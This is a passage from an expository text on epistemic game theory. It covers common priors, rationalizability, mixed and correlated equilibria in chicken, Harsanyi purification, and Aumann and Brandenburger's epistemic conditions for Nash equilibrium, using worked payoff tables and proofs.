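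In place of the common prior, Nau and McCardle assume that the players avoid losses as a group. They also assume that the players value money in proportion to its amount, know each other's payoffs and accept the observer's gambles at any stakes she sets. Those idealisations are familiar, but the demand on the group is new. De Finetti's argument is persuasive because the incoherent person herself is certain to lose. In Bernheim's game, Ann is not certain to lose if she chooses top. She expects Bob to choose right, and if he did, she would get 7 from the game and another 9 from the observer. Whenever they choose among the corners, her gambles and Bob's together are bound to lose money or at best break even, but she has no obvious reason to care about the combined result.

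Nau and McCardle call the step from individuals to the group an "inductive extrapolation", and point out that economists routinely assume that financial markets offer no sure profits. Traders who look for such profits soon eliminate them, but in a game that two people play once, there may be no observer and no second chance. By the betting theorem, ruling out sure losses for a group also amounts to requiring a common prior. Their theorem clarifies what the assumption involves, but someone who doubts that rational people must share a prior will probably doubt that they must be jointly coherent.

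### Different priors in a zero-sum game

If the players' priors differ, Aumann's theorem yields only a subjective correlated equilibrium, in which each player's incentive constraints hold for his own distribution. Aumann used the following zero-sum game to show how much weaker this is. The numbers are Ann's payoffs, and Bob's are their negatives.

| | Bob: left | Bob: centre | Bob: right |
|---|---|---|---|
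| **Ann: top** | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **Ann: middle** | −2 | 9 | −9 |
| **Ann: bottom** | −2 | −9 | 9 |

Ann can guarantee herself at least 1 by choosing top, and Bob can limit her to at most 1 by choosing left. The pair (top, left) is the game's only correlated equilibrium, and Aumann found the case for it "extremely compelling".

Now suppose that Ann never chooses top and Bob never chooses left. In the remaining four cells, Ann wins 9 from Bob at middle–centre and bottom–right, and Bob wins 9 from Ann at the other two. Ann's prior gives each of her winning cells probability 1/3 and each of the others 1/6. Bob's prior does the same for his own winning cells. When Ann is about to choose middle, she thinks Bob will choose centre with probability 2/3, so she expects 9 × 2/3 − 9 × 1/3 = 3. Top would give her 2 and bottom −3. Similarly, she expects 3 when she is about to choose bottom, and Bob expects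 3 from centre or right, while left would give him 2. Both players are therefore rational at every state, and both expect to win 3, although one player's gain is always the other's loss.

The example generalizes. An action is weakly dominated if some alternative is never worse and sometimes better. Aumann notes that any two-person game without such actions has a subjective correlated equilibrium in which each player expects a payoff arbitrarily close to the highest the game offers them. In chicken, for example, both drivers could expect nearly 7, because each is almost certain that the other will yield. He concluded that different priors hide the conflict of interest that game theory is supposed to study.

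Mailath and Samuelson (2019), in *Learning under Diverse World Views*, observe that models with different priors put almost no restriction on how one person's beliefs relate to another's. A theory that permits nearly everything predicts very little, so economists have a good reason to prefer common priors, but this is not evidence that rational people have them. Two poker players may each expect to beat the other, and it would be hard to say which of them is irrational.

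### Rationalizability

*Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* disputes the idea that "anything can happen" once the common prior is dropped. Common knowledge of rationality then implies rationalizability, a concept that Bernheim and David Pearce introduced independently in 1984. In *Rationalizability and Correlated Equilibria*, Brandenburger and Dekel (1987) define an action as rationalizable if it belongs to some collection of action sets, one for each player, in which every action is a best reply to some conjecture that gives positive probability only to the other players' actions in those sets.

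One can find the rationalizable actions by repeatedly deleting strictly dominated ones. Nau and McCardle give a small example:

| | Bob: left | Bob: right |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: top** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **Ann: bottom** | 1, 1 | 0, 2 |

Bottom is worse for Ann than top whatever Bob does, so she will not choose it if she is rational. Right makes sense for Bob only if he thinks Ann is fairly likely to choose bottom. If he knows that she is rational, he chooses left, so only top and left are rationalizable.

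In Bernheim's three-by-three game, the procedure deletes nothing. Ann would choose top if she expected right, Bob would choose right if he expected bottom, Ann would choose bottom if she expected left, and Bob would choose left if he expected top. Each action is justified by the next, in a circle like the one in matching pennies. These four are the actions that joint coherence rules out. A common prior can therefore affect which actions are possible, as well as how probable they are.

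Brandenburger and Dekel credit Tommy Tan and Sérgio Werlang, along with Bernheim, with formal proofs that common knowledge of rationality is equivalent to rationalizability. Their own theorem shows that the rationalizable actions are exactly those played in some a posteriori equilibrium. This concept, from Aumann's 1974 article, requires every player to choose optimally whatever information arrives, even if the player had given it probability zero. It is stricter than subjective correlated equilibrium, which requires a player's plan to be optimal only before any information arrives. Under the weaker requirement, if Ann's prior gives some group of states probability zero, she loses nothing by planning to take a dominated action there, but Bob may think those states likely and respond to the action. A posteriori equilibrium rules this out because Ann's action must be optimal in those states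 too.

To prove one direction, they imagine a mediator who may recommend any combination of rationalizable actions. Each such action is a best reply to some conjecture about the others' rationalizable actions. If each player holds that conjecture on hearing the recommendation, every player has reason to obey. The construction allows the players to have different priors. With a common prior it would usually fail, because all their conjectures would have to come from a single distribution. For the other direction, each action that a player takes at some state of an a posteriori equilibrium is a best reply to a conjecture about actions that the others take at some state of it. All these actions are therefore rationalizable.

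The theorem applies to expected payoffs as well. Brandenburger and Dekel show that the payoffs a player can expect from a best reply to some conjecture about rationalizable actions form an interval. All the actions in Aumann's zero-sum game are rationalizable. Ann expects 1 if she is certain that Bob will choose left and 9 if she is certain of centre, so she can rationally expect any payoff from 1 to 9 unless there is a common prior, in which case she can expect only the value of the game, which is 1.

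The concept has two versions when there are three or more players. Bernheim and Pearce required each player to believe that the others act independently, while the definition above allows a conjecture in which the others' actions are correlated. Brandenburger and Dekel illustrate the difference with a game in which the first player chooses up or down, the second left or right, and the third A, B or C. The third player gets 1 from A if the first chooses up, 1 from C if the first chooses down, 0.7 from B if the others choose up and left or down and right, and 0 otherwise.

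If the third player assigns probability 1/2 each to up–left and down–right, B is the best choice, since it gives 0.7 for certain and the alternatives give 0.5 on average. But suppose the third player believes that the other two act independently and that the first chooses up with probability p. The probability of up–left or down–right is then at most the larger of p and 1 − p, so B's expected payoff is at most 0.7 times that of the better of A and C. B is therefore not rationalizable under the original definition. As with Aumann's business-school graduates, the correlated belief does not imply that the first two players communicate.

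## What a mixed equilibrium demands of the players' beliefs

A Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which the players' actions are statistically independent. In a game like chicken, Aumann's assumptions allow this independence but do not imply it. Justifying a mixed equilibrium therefore requires a further restriction on what the players believe about each other's actions and beliefs.

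### Independent actions in Aumann's model

In chicken's mixed equilibrium, each driver independently yields with probability 2/3. To represent it, Aumann's model needs four states, one for each pair of actions. The prior gives 4/9 to both yielding, 2/9 to each state in which only one driver yields, and 1/9 to both daring. Each driver learns only their own action. If Ann yields, her probability that Bob yields is (4/9) / (6/9) = 2/3. If she dares, it is also (2/9) / (3/9) = 2/3. At that probability, yielding and daring give her the same expected payoff, so she is Bayes rational at every state, and so is Bob.

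Halpern and Moses distinguish the two kinds of equilibrium by a player's beliefs about the others. If the prior over action profiles is a product, these beliefs are the same whichever action he takes, but in other correlated equilibria they can vary with his action. The table shows Ann's probability that Bob yields in three correlated equilibria of chicken. The last is an example from Aumann, which puts probability 0.1 on the crash and 0.3 on each other outcome.

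| | When Ann yields | When Ann dares |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed equilibrium | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Equal thirds | 1/2 | 1 |
| Aumann's 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.1 | 1/2 | 3/4 |

Ann and Bob each yield with probability 2/3 in both the mixed equilibrium and the equal-thirds distribution, so someone who watched only one driver could not tell which of the two the drivers were playing. But their actions are independent only in the mixed equilibrium. In a two-by-two distribution, actions are independent exactly when the probabilities on one diagonal have the same product as those on the other. This holds for the mixed equilibrium, because 4/9 × 1/9 = 2/9 × 2/9, but not for the equal-thirds distribution, because 1/3 × 0 ≠ 1/3 × 1/3.

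The product distributions form a curved surface, and the Nash equilibria are the points where it meets the polytope of correlated equilibria. *Combinatorics of Correlated Equilibria* (Brandenburg, Hollering and Portakal, 2022) illustrates this with two cars at a crossing. A driver who goes while the other stops gets 1, a driver who stops gets 0, and each gets −99 if they crash. The surface meets the polytope at three points, including a mixed equilibrium in which each driver goes with probability 1/100. Both cars then stop about 98 per cent of the time, and each driver's expected payoff is 0. A traffic light that lets one car through at a time, each equally often, would give each driver an expected payoff of 1/2.

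Aumann's theorem allows the drivers' information to be correlated. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, rational players who act on private signals reach a Nash equilibrium if the signals are independent, and a correlated equilibrium if the signals may be correlated. Which case applies depends on the players' circumstances. Two drivers who see the same road and learned to drive in the same town probably have related information, and rationality doesn't require them to ignore it.

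In some games the product condition follows from Aumann's assumptions. In matching pennies, for example, the only correlated equilibrium is the mixed Nash equilibrium. Calvó-Armengol, in *The Set of Correlated Equilibria 2 x 2 Games*, finds a single correlated equilibrium in every two-by-two game of this competitive kind, so Aumann's assumptions are enough to select the Nash equilibrium in these games.

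### Beliefs about the other player's beliefs

In the mixed equilibrium, Bob assigns probability 2/3 to Ann yielding whatever he does, so Ann knows what he believes about her. In the equal-thirds distribution, she knows his belief only when she dares, because then he must be yielding. When she yields, he is equally likely to yield or dare. If he yields, he thinks she is as likely to dare as to yield, and if he dares, he is certain that she yields.

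In Aumann's distribution, Bob's opponent never knows what he believes about her action, because his belief depends on his own action and she always gives both of his actions positive probability. He thinks the probability that she yields is 1/2 if he yields and 3/4 if he dares. The distribution satisfies chicken's incentive constraints, because a driver who yields expects 4 and would expect 3.5 from daring, while a driver who dares expects 5.25 and would expect 5 from yielding.

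Aumann thought such uncertainty was often essential to real situations, and he called mixed equilibria "quite special and rather unnatural" because they exclude it. He wrote that in a mixed equilibrium, the players act as if they all had the same beliefs about what each player will do and these beliefs were common knowledge.

Aumann added a caution about the words "as if", because players may have further information that never changes what they do. In his example, three players each choose 0 or 1, and each gets 1 if the sum is odd and 0 if it is even. It is an equilibrium for each to toss a fair coin. Suppose the second player sees the first player's coin. The second player is now certain what the first will do, while the third still thinks both numbers equally likely. But the second player cannot use this knowledge, because the third player's coin makes the sum as likely to be odd as even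 whatever the second chooses. If the second player sees the first coin only through a noisy channel, the first player doesn't know what the second believes either. Aumann regarded these situations as equivalent for practical purposes, since the extra information never changes anyone's action.

In chicken the caution is unnecessary. Suppose Ann has extra information about Bob and yields on several different signals. Since she is rational, yielding must be at least as good as daring at each of them. In the mixed equilibrium her average advantage from yielding across these signals is zero, so it must be exactly zero at every signal with positive probability. She is indifferent only if her conjecture is that Bob yields with probability 2/3. The same reasoning applies when she dares, and it applies to Bob. So in any model of rational drivers that produces the mixed equilibrium, each driver holds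 this conjecture about the other at every state with positive probability, and their conjectures are common knowledge.

### Correlation in a third player's mind

With three players, independence also restricts each player's beliefs about the other two players' combined choices. Aumann illustrated this with a game from his 1974 article. Ann chooses top or bottom, Bob chooses left or right, and Carol chooses first, middle or last. The payoffs are listed in the order Ann, Bob, Carol.

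| Ann and Bob | Carol: first | Carol: middle | Carol: last |
|---|---|---|---|
| **top, left** | 0, 0, 3 | 2, 2, 2 | 0, 0, 0 |
| **top, right** | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| **bottom, left** | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| **bottom, right** | 0, 0, 0 | 2, 2, 2 | 0, 0, 3 |

Suppose that Ann and Bob play top–left or bottom–right with probability 1/2 each, and that Carol doesn't know which. She chooses middle, which gives her 2 for certain, because first or last would give her 3 only half the time, an average of 1.5. Everyone then gets 2, and Ann and Bob would get 0 if either switched alone, so this is a correlated equilibrium.

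If Ann and Bob instead toss separate coins, each still chooses either action with probability 1/2, but they reach top–left or bottom–right only half the time. Carol still chooses middle, which now gives her 1 on average, because first or last would give her only 3/4. This is a Nash equilibrium, and each player's expected payoff is 1. Aumann states that no mixed equilibrium of the game gives any player more than 1.

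Ann and Bob cannot escape by settling on top–left, because Carol would then choose her first action, which gives her 3 and leaves them with nothing. They need her to be sure that their actions fit together but unsure which pair they have chosen. A product distribution cannot represent that belief, but the belief is not irrational, and it does not imply that Ann and Bob are conspiring. Like Aumann's business-school graduates, they may have learned the same thing from a source that Carol cannot see.

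### The indifference problem

Mixed equilibrium has another difficulty, already seen in matching pennies: a player has no reason of his own to use the equilibrium probabilities. At chicken's mixed equilibrium, Ann's two incentive constraints are

- for yielding: 4/9 × (6 − 7) + 2/9 × (2 − 0) = 0
- for daring: 2/9 × (7 − 6) + 1/9 × (0 − 2) = 0.

Both of Ann's constraints hold with equality, and so do Bob's. Ann does equally well whether she yields always, never, or some of the time. In the equal-thirds distribution, by contrast, the left-hand side of each constraint is 1/3, so each driver strictly prefers the action they take.

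The equalities are unavoidable because a player who mixes between two actions, and has the same beliefs about the others whichever one he plays, must find the two equally good. Aumann pointed out that a player randomises in equilibrium only to keep the others from deviating. He also found it hard to believe that serious people would base important decisions on a coin flip.

One traditional justification for randomising, which the Stanford Encyclopedia traces to von Neumann and Morgenstern, is that it hides a player's choice from the opponent. This makes sense in matching pennies, where Ann loses if Bob can predict her. In chicken, however, a driver who is going to dare wants the other to know it, because the other will then yield.

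A second answer is that a mixed strategy describes the share of a population that takes each action, so no individual has to randomise. Two thirds of drivers always yield, one third always dare, and they meet at random, which makes their actions independent. But each driver is still indifferent between yielding and daring, so something else has to explain why the proportions are two to one.

Aumann's own answer was to place the probabilities in other people's minds, as in the three-state model. Forges and Ray recount that his 1974 article already defined a mixed strategy as choosing a definite action according to an event that only the player observes, that is independent of what the others know, and whose probability everyone agrees on. Ann could, for example, base her action on the colour of the first car she saw that morning. She then doesn't need a roulette wheel, but this doesn't give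 her a reason to base her action on the colour of a car, and if she has no such reason, Bob has no obvious reason to settle on 2/3.

The belief reading also weakens what the equilibrium predicts, because only the players' conjectures are in equilibrium. If both drivers hold the conjecture 2/3, either action is rational for each, so any of the four outcomes may occur.

Correlated equilibrium can have this problem too. The only correlated equilibrium of matching pennies leaves both players indifferent, so a mediator could not give either of them a strict reason to obey. Viossat, in *The Geometry of Nash Equilibria and Correlated Equilibria*, shows that something similar holds in every two-person zero-sum game. Whenever a player takes an action in a correlated equilibrium, every other action of his that occurs in some correlated equilibrium would have been just as good. In Chicken, a mediator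 can give both players a strict reason to obey. Chicken is what Roger Myerson named an elementary game, which Viossat (2003), in *Elementary Games and Games Whose Correlated Equilibrium Polytope Has Full Dimension*, defines as a game with a correlated equilibrium that satisfies every incentive constraint strictly.

### Harsanyi's purification

The leading reply to the indifference problem is Harsanyi's purification theorem of 1973. Harsanyi observed that a payoff table only approximates what people care about. Each player also has small private inclinations, or moods, which the others don't know. These break the ties, so the player's choice looks random to anyone who can't observe them.

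Suppose, for example, that daring in Chicken gives each driver a small thrill worth ε · t on top of the payoffs in the table, where the driver's mood t is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Each driver knows their own t but not the other's, and the two moods are independent.

Let q be the probability that Bob yields. Ann expects 2 + 4q from yielding and 7q + εt from daring, so she dares if εt is greater than 2 − 3q. In other words, she yields when her mood is below the threshold (2 − 3q)/ε. Because her mood is uniform between 0 and 1, this threshold is also the probability that she yields, provided it lies in that range. In a symmetric equilibrium she yields as often as Bob does, so

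q = (2 − 3q)/ε, which gives q = 2/(3 + ε).

If ε is 0.1, each driver yields when their mood is below about 0.645 and dares when it is above. A driver is indifferent only when their mood is exactly at the threshold, which has probability zero. At any other mood, they have one best action and take it. As ε shrinks towards zero, q approaches 2/3, the probability in the mixed equilibrium. The drivers produce this frequency by each following their own inclination, without aiming for it.

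Harsanyi proved that, for any regular equilibrium, games with small independent moods have equilibria without randomisation that approach it as the moods become negligible. *Extreme Equilibria* (Rudov, Sandomirskiy and Yariv, 2026) explains a regular equilibrium as one that remains stable when the payoffs change slightly. In almost all finite games, every equilibrium is regular, so Harsanyi's result applies very generally.

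Under the theorem, each player has a motive for what he does, which he lacks when he follows a roulette wheel or the colour of a passing car. But the argument for the mixed equilibrium depends on the moods being independent. Ann can then infer nothing about Bob's mood from her own, so her conjecture is the same whether she yields or dares, which is the product condition again. Suppose instead that the moods follow the pattern of Aumann's device with outcomes A, B and C. Ann feels bold only at A, Bob feels bold only at C, and boldness adds a tiny amount to the payoff from daring. It is then an equilibrium for each driver to dare when bold and yield otherwise, because both already strictly preferred these actions in the three-state model. As the added payoff shrinks to zero, play stays at the equal-thirds distribution and doesn't approach the mixed equilibrium. Moods could plausibly be correlated,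 since the same weather or football result may affect both drivers.

Purification also does not explain where the conjectures come from. With ε at 0.1, Ann yields in every mood if her probability that Bob yields is below about 0.633, and dares in every mood if it is above about 0.667. Her mood affects her choice only between those values. Smaller moods narrow this range, so the drivers' conjectures must match the equilibrium more closely. The game with moods also keeps the equilibria in which one driver always yields and the other always dares. Harsanyi showed that a mixed equilibrium can arise without deliberate randomisation, but not that rational players have reason to expect it.

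*Reinterpreting Mixed Strategy Equilibria* uses a different source of private variation, which also revives the idea of concealment. Each of two players privately assigns some probability to his opponent's finding out his mixed strategy. Regular equilibria of almost all two-person games are again limits of equilibria in which nearly every type of player strictly prefers his strategy. The idea is appealing in matching pennies, where a player who fears discovery is safest with the even mixture.

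### Where the Nash equilibria lie

The indifference problem also has a geometrical side. The Nash equilibria need not form a convex set, and Nau, Gomez Canovas and Hansen (2004) proved in *On the geometry of Nash equilibria and correlated equilibria* that they all lie on the boundary of the polytope of correlated equilibria.

If a Nash equilibrium gives some action profile probability zero, it lies on the face of the polytope where that probability is zero. Otherwise every player uses all of his actions, so he is indifferent among them and every incentive constraint holds with equality. The equilibrium then lies on the faces that those constraints define. This argument works as long as some player's payoff depends on his own action. If no player's did, every constraint would be 0 ≥ 0 and define no face.

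Aumann's distribution for chicken, with 0.3 on each of three outcomes and 0.1 on the crash, lies in the interior of the polytope. Every outcome is possible, each driver strictly prefers the action they take, and the distribution remains a correlated equilibrium if its probabilities change slightly. No Nash equilibrium of chicken has all these properties. In matching pennies, the boundary result is trivial because the polytope is a single point in the three-dimensional space of distributions and so has no interior.

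In chicken, all three Nash equilibria are corners of the polytope of correlated equilibria. A Nash equilibrium that is not a corner is an average of other correlated equilibria, so for any linear standard, such as the sum of the players' payoffs, at least one of the others is at least as good. If the best correlated equilibrium by that standard is unique, it is strictly better than the Nash equilibrium. Rudov and colleagues prove that in almost all games a Nash equilibrium is a corner exactly when at most two players randomise.

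Their argument for players with two actions each is by counting. With n players there are 2n incentive constraints, so by a standard fact about linear programmes, a corner of the set of correlated equilibria can give positive probability to at most 2n + 1 action profiles. If everyone mixes, all 2ⁿ profiles have positive probability. With two players that is four profiles, which is within the limit of five, but with three players it is eight, which exceeds the limit of seven, so the equilibrium cannot be a corner. In the game of odd and even sums, for example, each of the three players expects 1/2 when all of them toss coins, although they could all get 1 for certain if one of them chose 1 and the others 0.

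An equilibrium can be a corner without being good. In the game with Carol, only Ann and Bob randomise in the mixed equilibrium. That equilibrium is a corner, but correlation doubles everyone's payoff.

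## Conditions on knowledge and belief that yield Nash equilibrium

In any model of rational drivers that produces chicken's mixed equilibrium, the drivers' conjectures about each other are common knowledge. Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, asked the reverse question of how much players must know about each other before their beliefs have to form a Nash equilibrium. Economists had often written that the equilibrium must be common knowledge. Aumann had gone further in 1987, writing that the assumption of common knowledge "underlies all of game theory and much of economic theory". He and Brandenburger withdrew that claim. Their theorem requires no common knowledge for two players, and for three or more it requires common knowledge only of the players' conjectures.

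Aumann's 1987 theorem describes the distribution of play over all the states, while the 1995 results concern what the players believe at one particular state. In the 1995 results, to "know" something means to give it probability one, and a player can do that even when it is false. The theorems therefore assume less than they would if players could know only what is true.

### Players who know each other's actions

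If every player is rational, knows his own payoffs and knows what the others will do, then their actions form a Nash equilibrium. Each player's action is a best reply to what he believes the others will do, and since this belief is correct, his action is also a best reply to what they actually do.

No player has to know that the others are rational. Aumann and Brandenburger illustrate this with a version of the meeting-place game in which Ann and Bob get 2 each if they meet at the first place, 1 each if they meet at the second, and 0 if they miss each other. Their model has six equally likely states:

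| State | Ann goes to | Bob goes to | Ann cannot exclude | Bob cannot exclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | first | first | 1, 2 | 1, 3 |
| 2 | first | second | 1, 2 | 2, 5 |
| 3 | second | first | 3, 4 | 1, 3 |
| 4 | second | second | 3, 4 | 4, 6 |
| 5 | second | second | 5, 6 | 2, 5 |
| 6 | second | second | 5, 6 | 4, 6 |

At state 6, Ann and Bob each know that the other is going to the second place, so going there is rational for both and their actions form an equilibrium. But Ann thinks state 5 is equally likely. In state 5, Bob would think Ann equally likely to go to either place, so his expected payoff would be 1 from the first place and 1/2 from the second, yet he would go to the second. Ann therefore thinks there is a 1/2 probability that Bob is irrational, and Bob has the same doubt about her.

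Matching pennies has no equilibrium in pure strategies, so two rational players cannot both know what the other will do. For games like this, Aumann and Brandenburger study the players' conjectures instead of their actions.

### Two players who know each other's conjectures

Their first theorem says that if the payoffs, the players' rationality and their conjectures are all mutual knowledge in a two-player game, then the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium. Let φ be Ann's conjecture about Bob's action and ψ Bob's conjecture about hers. The proof has four steps:

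1. Take any action a to which ψ gives positive probability, so that Bob thinks Ann may play it.
2. Bob gives probability one to Ann's being rational, to her conjecture's being φ, and to her having the payoffs in the table. An event with positive probability and three events with probability one must all occur together at some state.
3. At that state, Ann plays a, and she is rational with the conjecture φ. So a is a best reply to φ.
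4. By the same argument with the roles swapped, every action to which φ gives positive probability is a best reply to ψ.

Now read ψ as a mixed strategy for Ann and φ as one for Bob. Each uses only best replies to the other, so together they are a Nash equilibrium. ∎

The proof uses neither a common prior nor common knowledge. Tommy Tan and Sérgio Werlang had reached the same conclusion in 1988, but they assumed that the payoffs, the conjectures and the players' rationality were all common knowledge.

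In matching pennies, the theorem rules out Ann's conjecture that Bob will show heads with probability 0.6. If Bob knows this conjecture and knows that Ann is rational, he is certain that she will show heads. If she knows that he is rational and certain of this, she must be certain that he will show tails, which contradicts the 0.6.

The theorem does not apply to the equal-thirds model of chicken. A driver in that model knows the other's conjecture only when daring, and the two drivers never dare together, so they never both know each other's conjectures.

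Rational players' conjectures need not form a Nash equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose Ann is certain that Bob will cooperate, Bob is certain that Ann will defect, and each knows what the other expects. Both defect, so both are rational. But their conjectures are not an equilibrium, because Ann expects Bob to cooperate, which is never a best reply. The theorem doesn't apply because Ann does not think that Bob is rational. Aumann and Brandenburger note that if the payoffs and conjectures are mutual knowledge, then the players' rationality is mutual knowledge exactly when the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium.

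### Three or more players

With a third player, Carol, Ann's conjecture is a distribution over the pairs of actions that Bob and Carol may take. This creates two new problems. Ann and Bob may disagree about Carol, in which case their conjectures don't give her a single mixed strategy. Ann may also think that Bob's and Carol's actions are correlated, whereas Nash equilibrium requires them to be independent.

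The second theorem deals with both problems by adding two assumptions, a common prior and common knowledge of the conjectures. The payoffs and the players' rationality still need only be mutual knowledge. If all this holds at a state to which the prior gives positive probability, then all the other players share the same conjecture about what each player will do, and these shared conjectures, viewed as mixed strategies, form a Nash equilibrium.

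Suppose the three players are Ann, Bob and Carol. Let F be the set of states at which their conjectures are common knowledge, and let Q(a, b, c) be the prior probability, given F, that Ann plays a, Bob plays b and Carol plays c. Ann's conjecture assigns probability φ(b, c) to Bob playing b and Carol playing c.

Consider the states in F at which Ann plays a. Leaving aside states of probability zero, they make up whole groups of her partition, because she knows her own action and knows what is common knowledge. In every one of these groups, she gives the pair (b, c) the probability φ(b, c). The prior probability of (b, c) across the groups is an average of these equal numbers, so it is also φ(b, c). This holds for every action of Ann's, so

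Q(a, b, c) = Q(a) · φ(b, c).

Summing over Ann's actions gives Q(b, c) = φ(b, c), so her conjecture φ is the marginal of Q on Bob's and Carol's actions. Bob's and Carol's conjectures are likewise marginals of Q. Ann and Bob therefore agree about Carol, since each assigns probability Q(c) to her action c.

Independence follows from applying the same equation to two players:

Q(a, b, c) = Q(a) · Q(b, c) and Q(a, b, c) = Q(b) · Q(a, c).

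Summing the second equation over a gives Q(b, c) = Q(b) · Q(c). Putting this into the first gives Q(a, b, c) = Q(a) · Q(b) · Q(c), which is a product distribution. Finally, as in the two-player proof, every action with positive probability is a best reply to that player's conjecture. These conjectures now treat the other players as independent, so the mixed strategies form a Nash equilibrium. ∎

The averaging is the same as in Aumann's proof for correlated equilibrium, except that common knowledge now keeps Ann's conjecture fixed, where before it could change with her action. Halpern and Moses obtain Nash equilibrium by requiring the prior over actions to be a product distribution, a condition that Aumann and Brandenburger instead derive from what the players know about each other's beliefs.

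### What fails when a condition is missing

Aumann and Brandenburger's first counterexample shows that common knowledge of each player's separate conjectures about the others is not enough to yield Nash equilibrium. The payoffs are listed in the order Ann, Bob, Carol.

| Ann and Bob | Carol: west | Carol: east |
|---|---|---|
| **top, left** | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| **top, right** | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
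| **bottom, left** | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| **bottom, right** | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 |

The common prior gives probability 1/4 to each of the four cells in which everyone gets 1, and each player learns only their own action. Any two actions are independent, but together they determine the third. Each player therefore thinks each of the others is equally likely to take either action. This is true at every state, so it is common knowledge.

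Everyone is also rational at every state. When Ann plays top, she thinks Bob and Carol are playing either left and west or right and east. Both top and bottom would then give her 1 for certain. When she plays bottom, she thinks they are playing either right and west or left and east, and top would give her 0. Bob and Carol each get 1 and would get 0 by switching.

Yet if all three tossed separate coins, their play would not be a Nash equilibrium, because top would give Ann a payoff of 1 only half the time, while bottom always gives her 1. Playing top is rational for her only because she believes that Bob's and Carol's actions are correlated. Nobody else knows her conjecture about their joint actions, because it depends on whether she is playing top or bottom.

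Two further counterexamples use a different game. Ann and Bob play matching pennies, where the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0. A third player, Carol, cannot affect their payoffs. She chooses between west, which gives her 3 if their coins match and 0 otherwise, and east, which always gives her 2. In the only Nash equilibrium, Ann and Bob each independently choose heads or tails with probability 1/2, so west has an expected payoff of 1.5 and Carol chooses east.

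Suppose instead that Carol thinks the coins match with probability 3/4, although she thinks each coin is equally likely to be heads or tails. Her expected payoff from west is then 2.25, so she chooses it. If Ann and Bob expect this, the players' conjectures about each individual's choice agree: each coin is 50-50 and Carol chooses west. These strategies are not a Nash equilibrium.

In the second counterexample, the players have a common prior and know one another's overall conjectures, but the conjectures are not common knowledge. The states form three boxes, each three times as probable as the next, and the four pairs of coins are equally likely within each box. Ann and Bob know which box they are in. Carol sometimes knows only that the state is either a match in one box or a mismatch in the next, and she then assigns probability 3/4 to a match.

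Suppose the true state is a match in the middle box. Carol thinks it is either that or a mismatch in the third box. Ann and Bob cannot tell whether the coins match, but they know Carol's conjecture because it would be the same in either case. If the state were in the third box, Ann and Bob would think it possible that Carol was certain of a match. Carol thinks the state may be in that box, so she does not know that they know her conjecture.

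The coins match only half the time over all three boxes. Carol can still assign probability 3/4 to a match because at other states, in the first box, she is certain of a mismatch. If her conjecture were common knowledge, there could be no such states to offset the 3/4. By adding more boxes, Aumann and Brandenburger extend the players' knowledge of the conjectures to any finite number of levels, and the separate conjectures still do not form an equilibrium.

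The third counterexample makes the overall conjectures common knowledge but drops the common prior. Ann and Bob always assign probability 1/2 to the coins matching, and Carol always assigns it 3/4. The result is the same as before, and it is not an equilibrium. No common prior fits these beliefs, because Ann and Carol can make a bet from which each expects to gain 1. Carol receives 3 from Ann when the coins match and pays her 5 when they don't.

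Aumann and Brandenburger also note that if we assume outright that the players' conjectures agree and are independent, mutual knowledge is enough for Nash equilibrium, and the players need no common prior. Aumann and Brandenburger found this of limited interest because independence seemed to them dubious as an assumption, though not necessarily as a conclusion. But their own theorem assumes a common prior, which is also open to doubt.

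### How could players know each other's conjectures?

The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, because players can "blunder" into a Nash equilibrium while knowing very little. But for every Nash equilibrium, Aumann and Brandenburger can construct a model in which their conditions hold, so the conditions don't exclude any equilibrium.

A more serious doubt is how the players could come to know each other's beliefs. In chicken, Ann may be sure that Bob is rational and still not know what probability he gives to her yielding. Aumann and Brandenburger accept that knowledge of each other's beliefs is a strong assumption, but they describe a case where it might hold. A woman is buying a car from a salesman who has statistics on how customers bargain. If she knows the statistics, she knows his conjecture about her. He may not know that she knows it, so such knowledge could be mutual without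 being common.

They do not want to overstate the importance of this story, and it is incomplete, because the two-player theorem also requires the salesman to know the customer's conjecture about him. She may have bought only two cars in her life, and he has no statistics on what she expects from salesmen. The story works better when both sides belong to large groups with published records, such as insurance companies and their customers.

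Their other defence is that the model is only a language for describing what players do and believe. It does not explain why they act as they do or what they should do. This makes the theorems hard to fault, but it also means that they do not justify Nash equilibrium to someone deciding how to play. A driver who wants to know what to expect of the other driver learns only that certain beliefs would be consistent with each other if both drivers already had them and knew it.

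In *Mutual knowledge of rationality and correct beliefs in n-person games*, Ismail (2022) asks how players could arrive at a common prior before the game. He assumes that they are rational and that their beliefs will prove correct once the game is played. Both assumptions can be mutual knowledge in two-player zero-sum games, but in general, mutual knowledge of both can lead to a contradiction.

Dekel and Gul were dissatisfied with this way of justifying Nash equilibrium, partly because they doubted the common prior. In the handbook chapter *Epistemic game theory*, Dekel and Siniscalchi think the theorems spell out the textbook idea of equilibrium as "rationality plus correct beliefs", and similarly conclude that equilibrium cannot come from strategic reasoning alone. This seems right for mixed equilibrium. The theorems assume that players know each other's conjectures instead of each other's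 strategies, but rationality doesn't guarantee either kind of knowledge.

### Later changes to the conditions

Aumann and Brandenburger stressed that their theorem does not assume common knowledge of rationality, even with three or more players. But Polak (1999) showed in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium, and Common Knowledge of Rationality* that if payoffs are common knowledge, as game theorists usually assume, the theorem's other conditions already imply common knowledge of rationality.

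The reason lies in the last step of the proof, where every action that some player thinks possible is a best reply to a conjecture that is common knowledge. Each player's conjecture and payoffs are the same at every state that matters for common knowledge, and the player's action there is a best reply, so the players are rational at all of those states. The argument does not apply to the two-player theorem, where the conjectures need only be mutual knowledge. Polak had presented the result in a working paper, *Epistemic conditions for Bayesian Nash equilibrium, and common knowledge of rationality* (1997), which also gives conditions for equilibrium in games where players are unsure of each other's payoffs.

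Barelli (2009), in *Consistency of beliefs and epistemic conditions for Nash and correlated equilibria*, weakened the common prior to a condition called action-consistency. It requires a distribution μ over the states such that, for every player i and action profile a,

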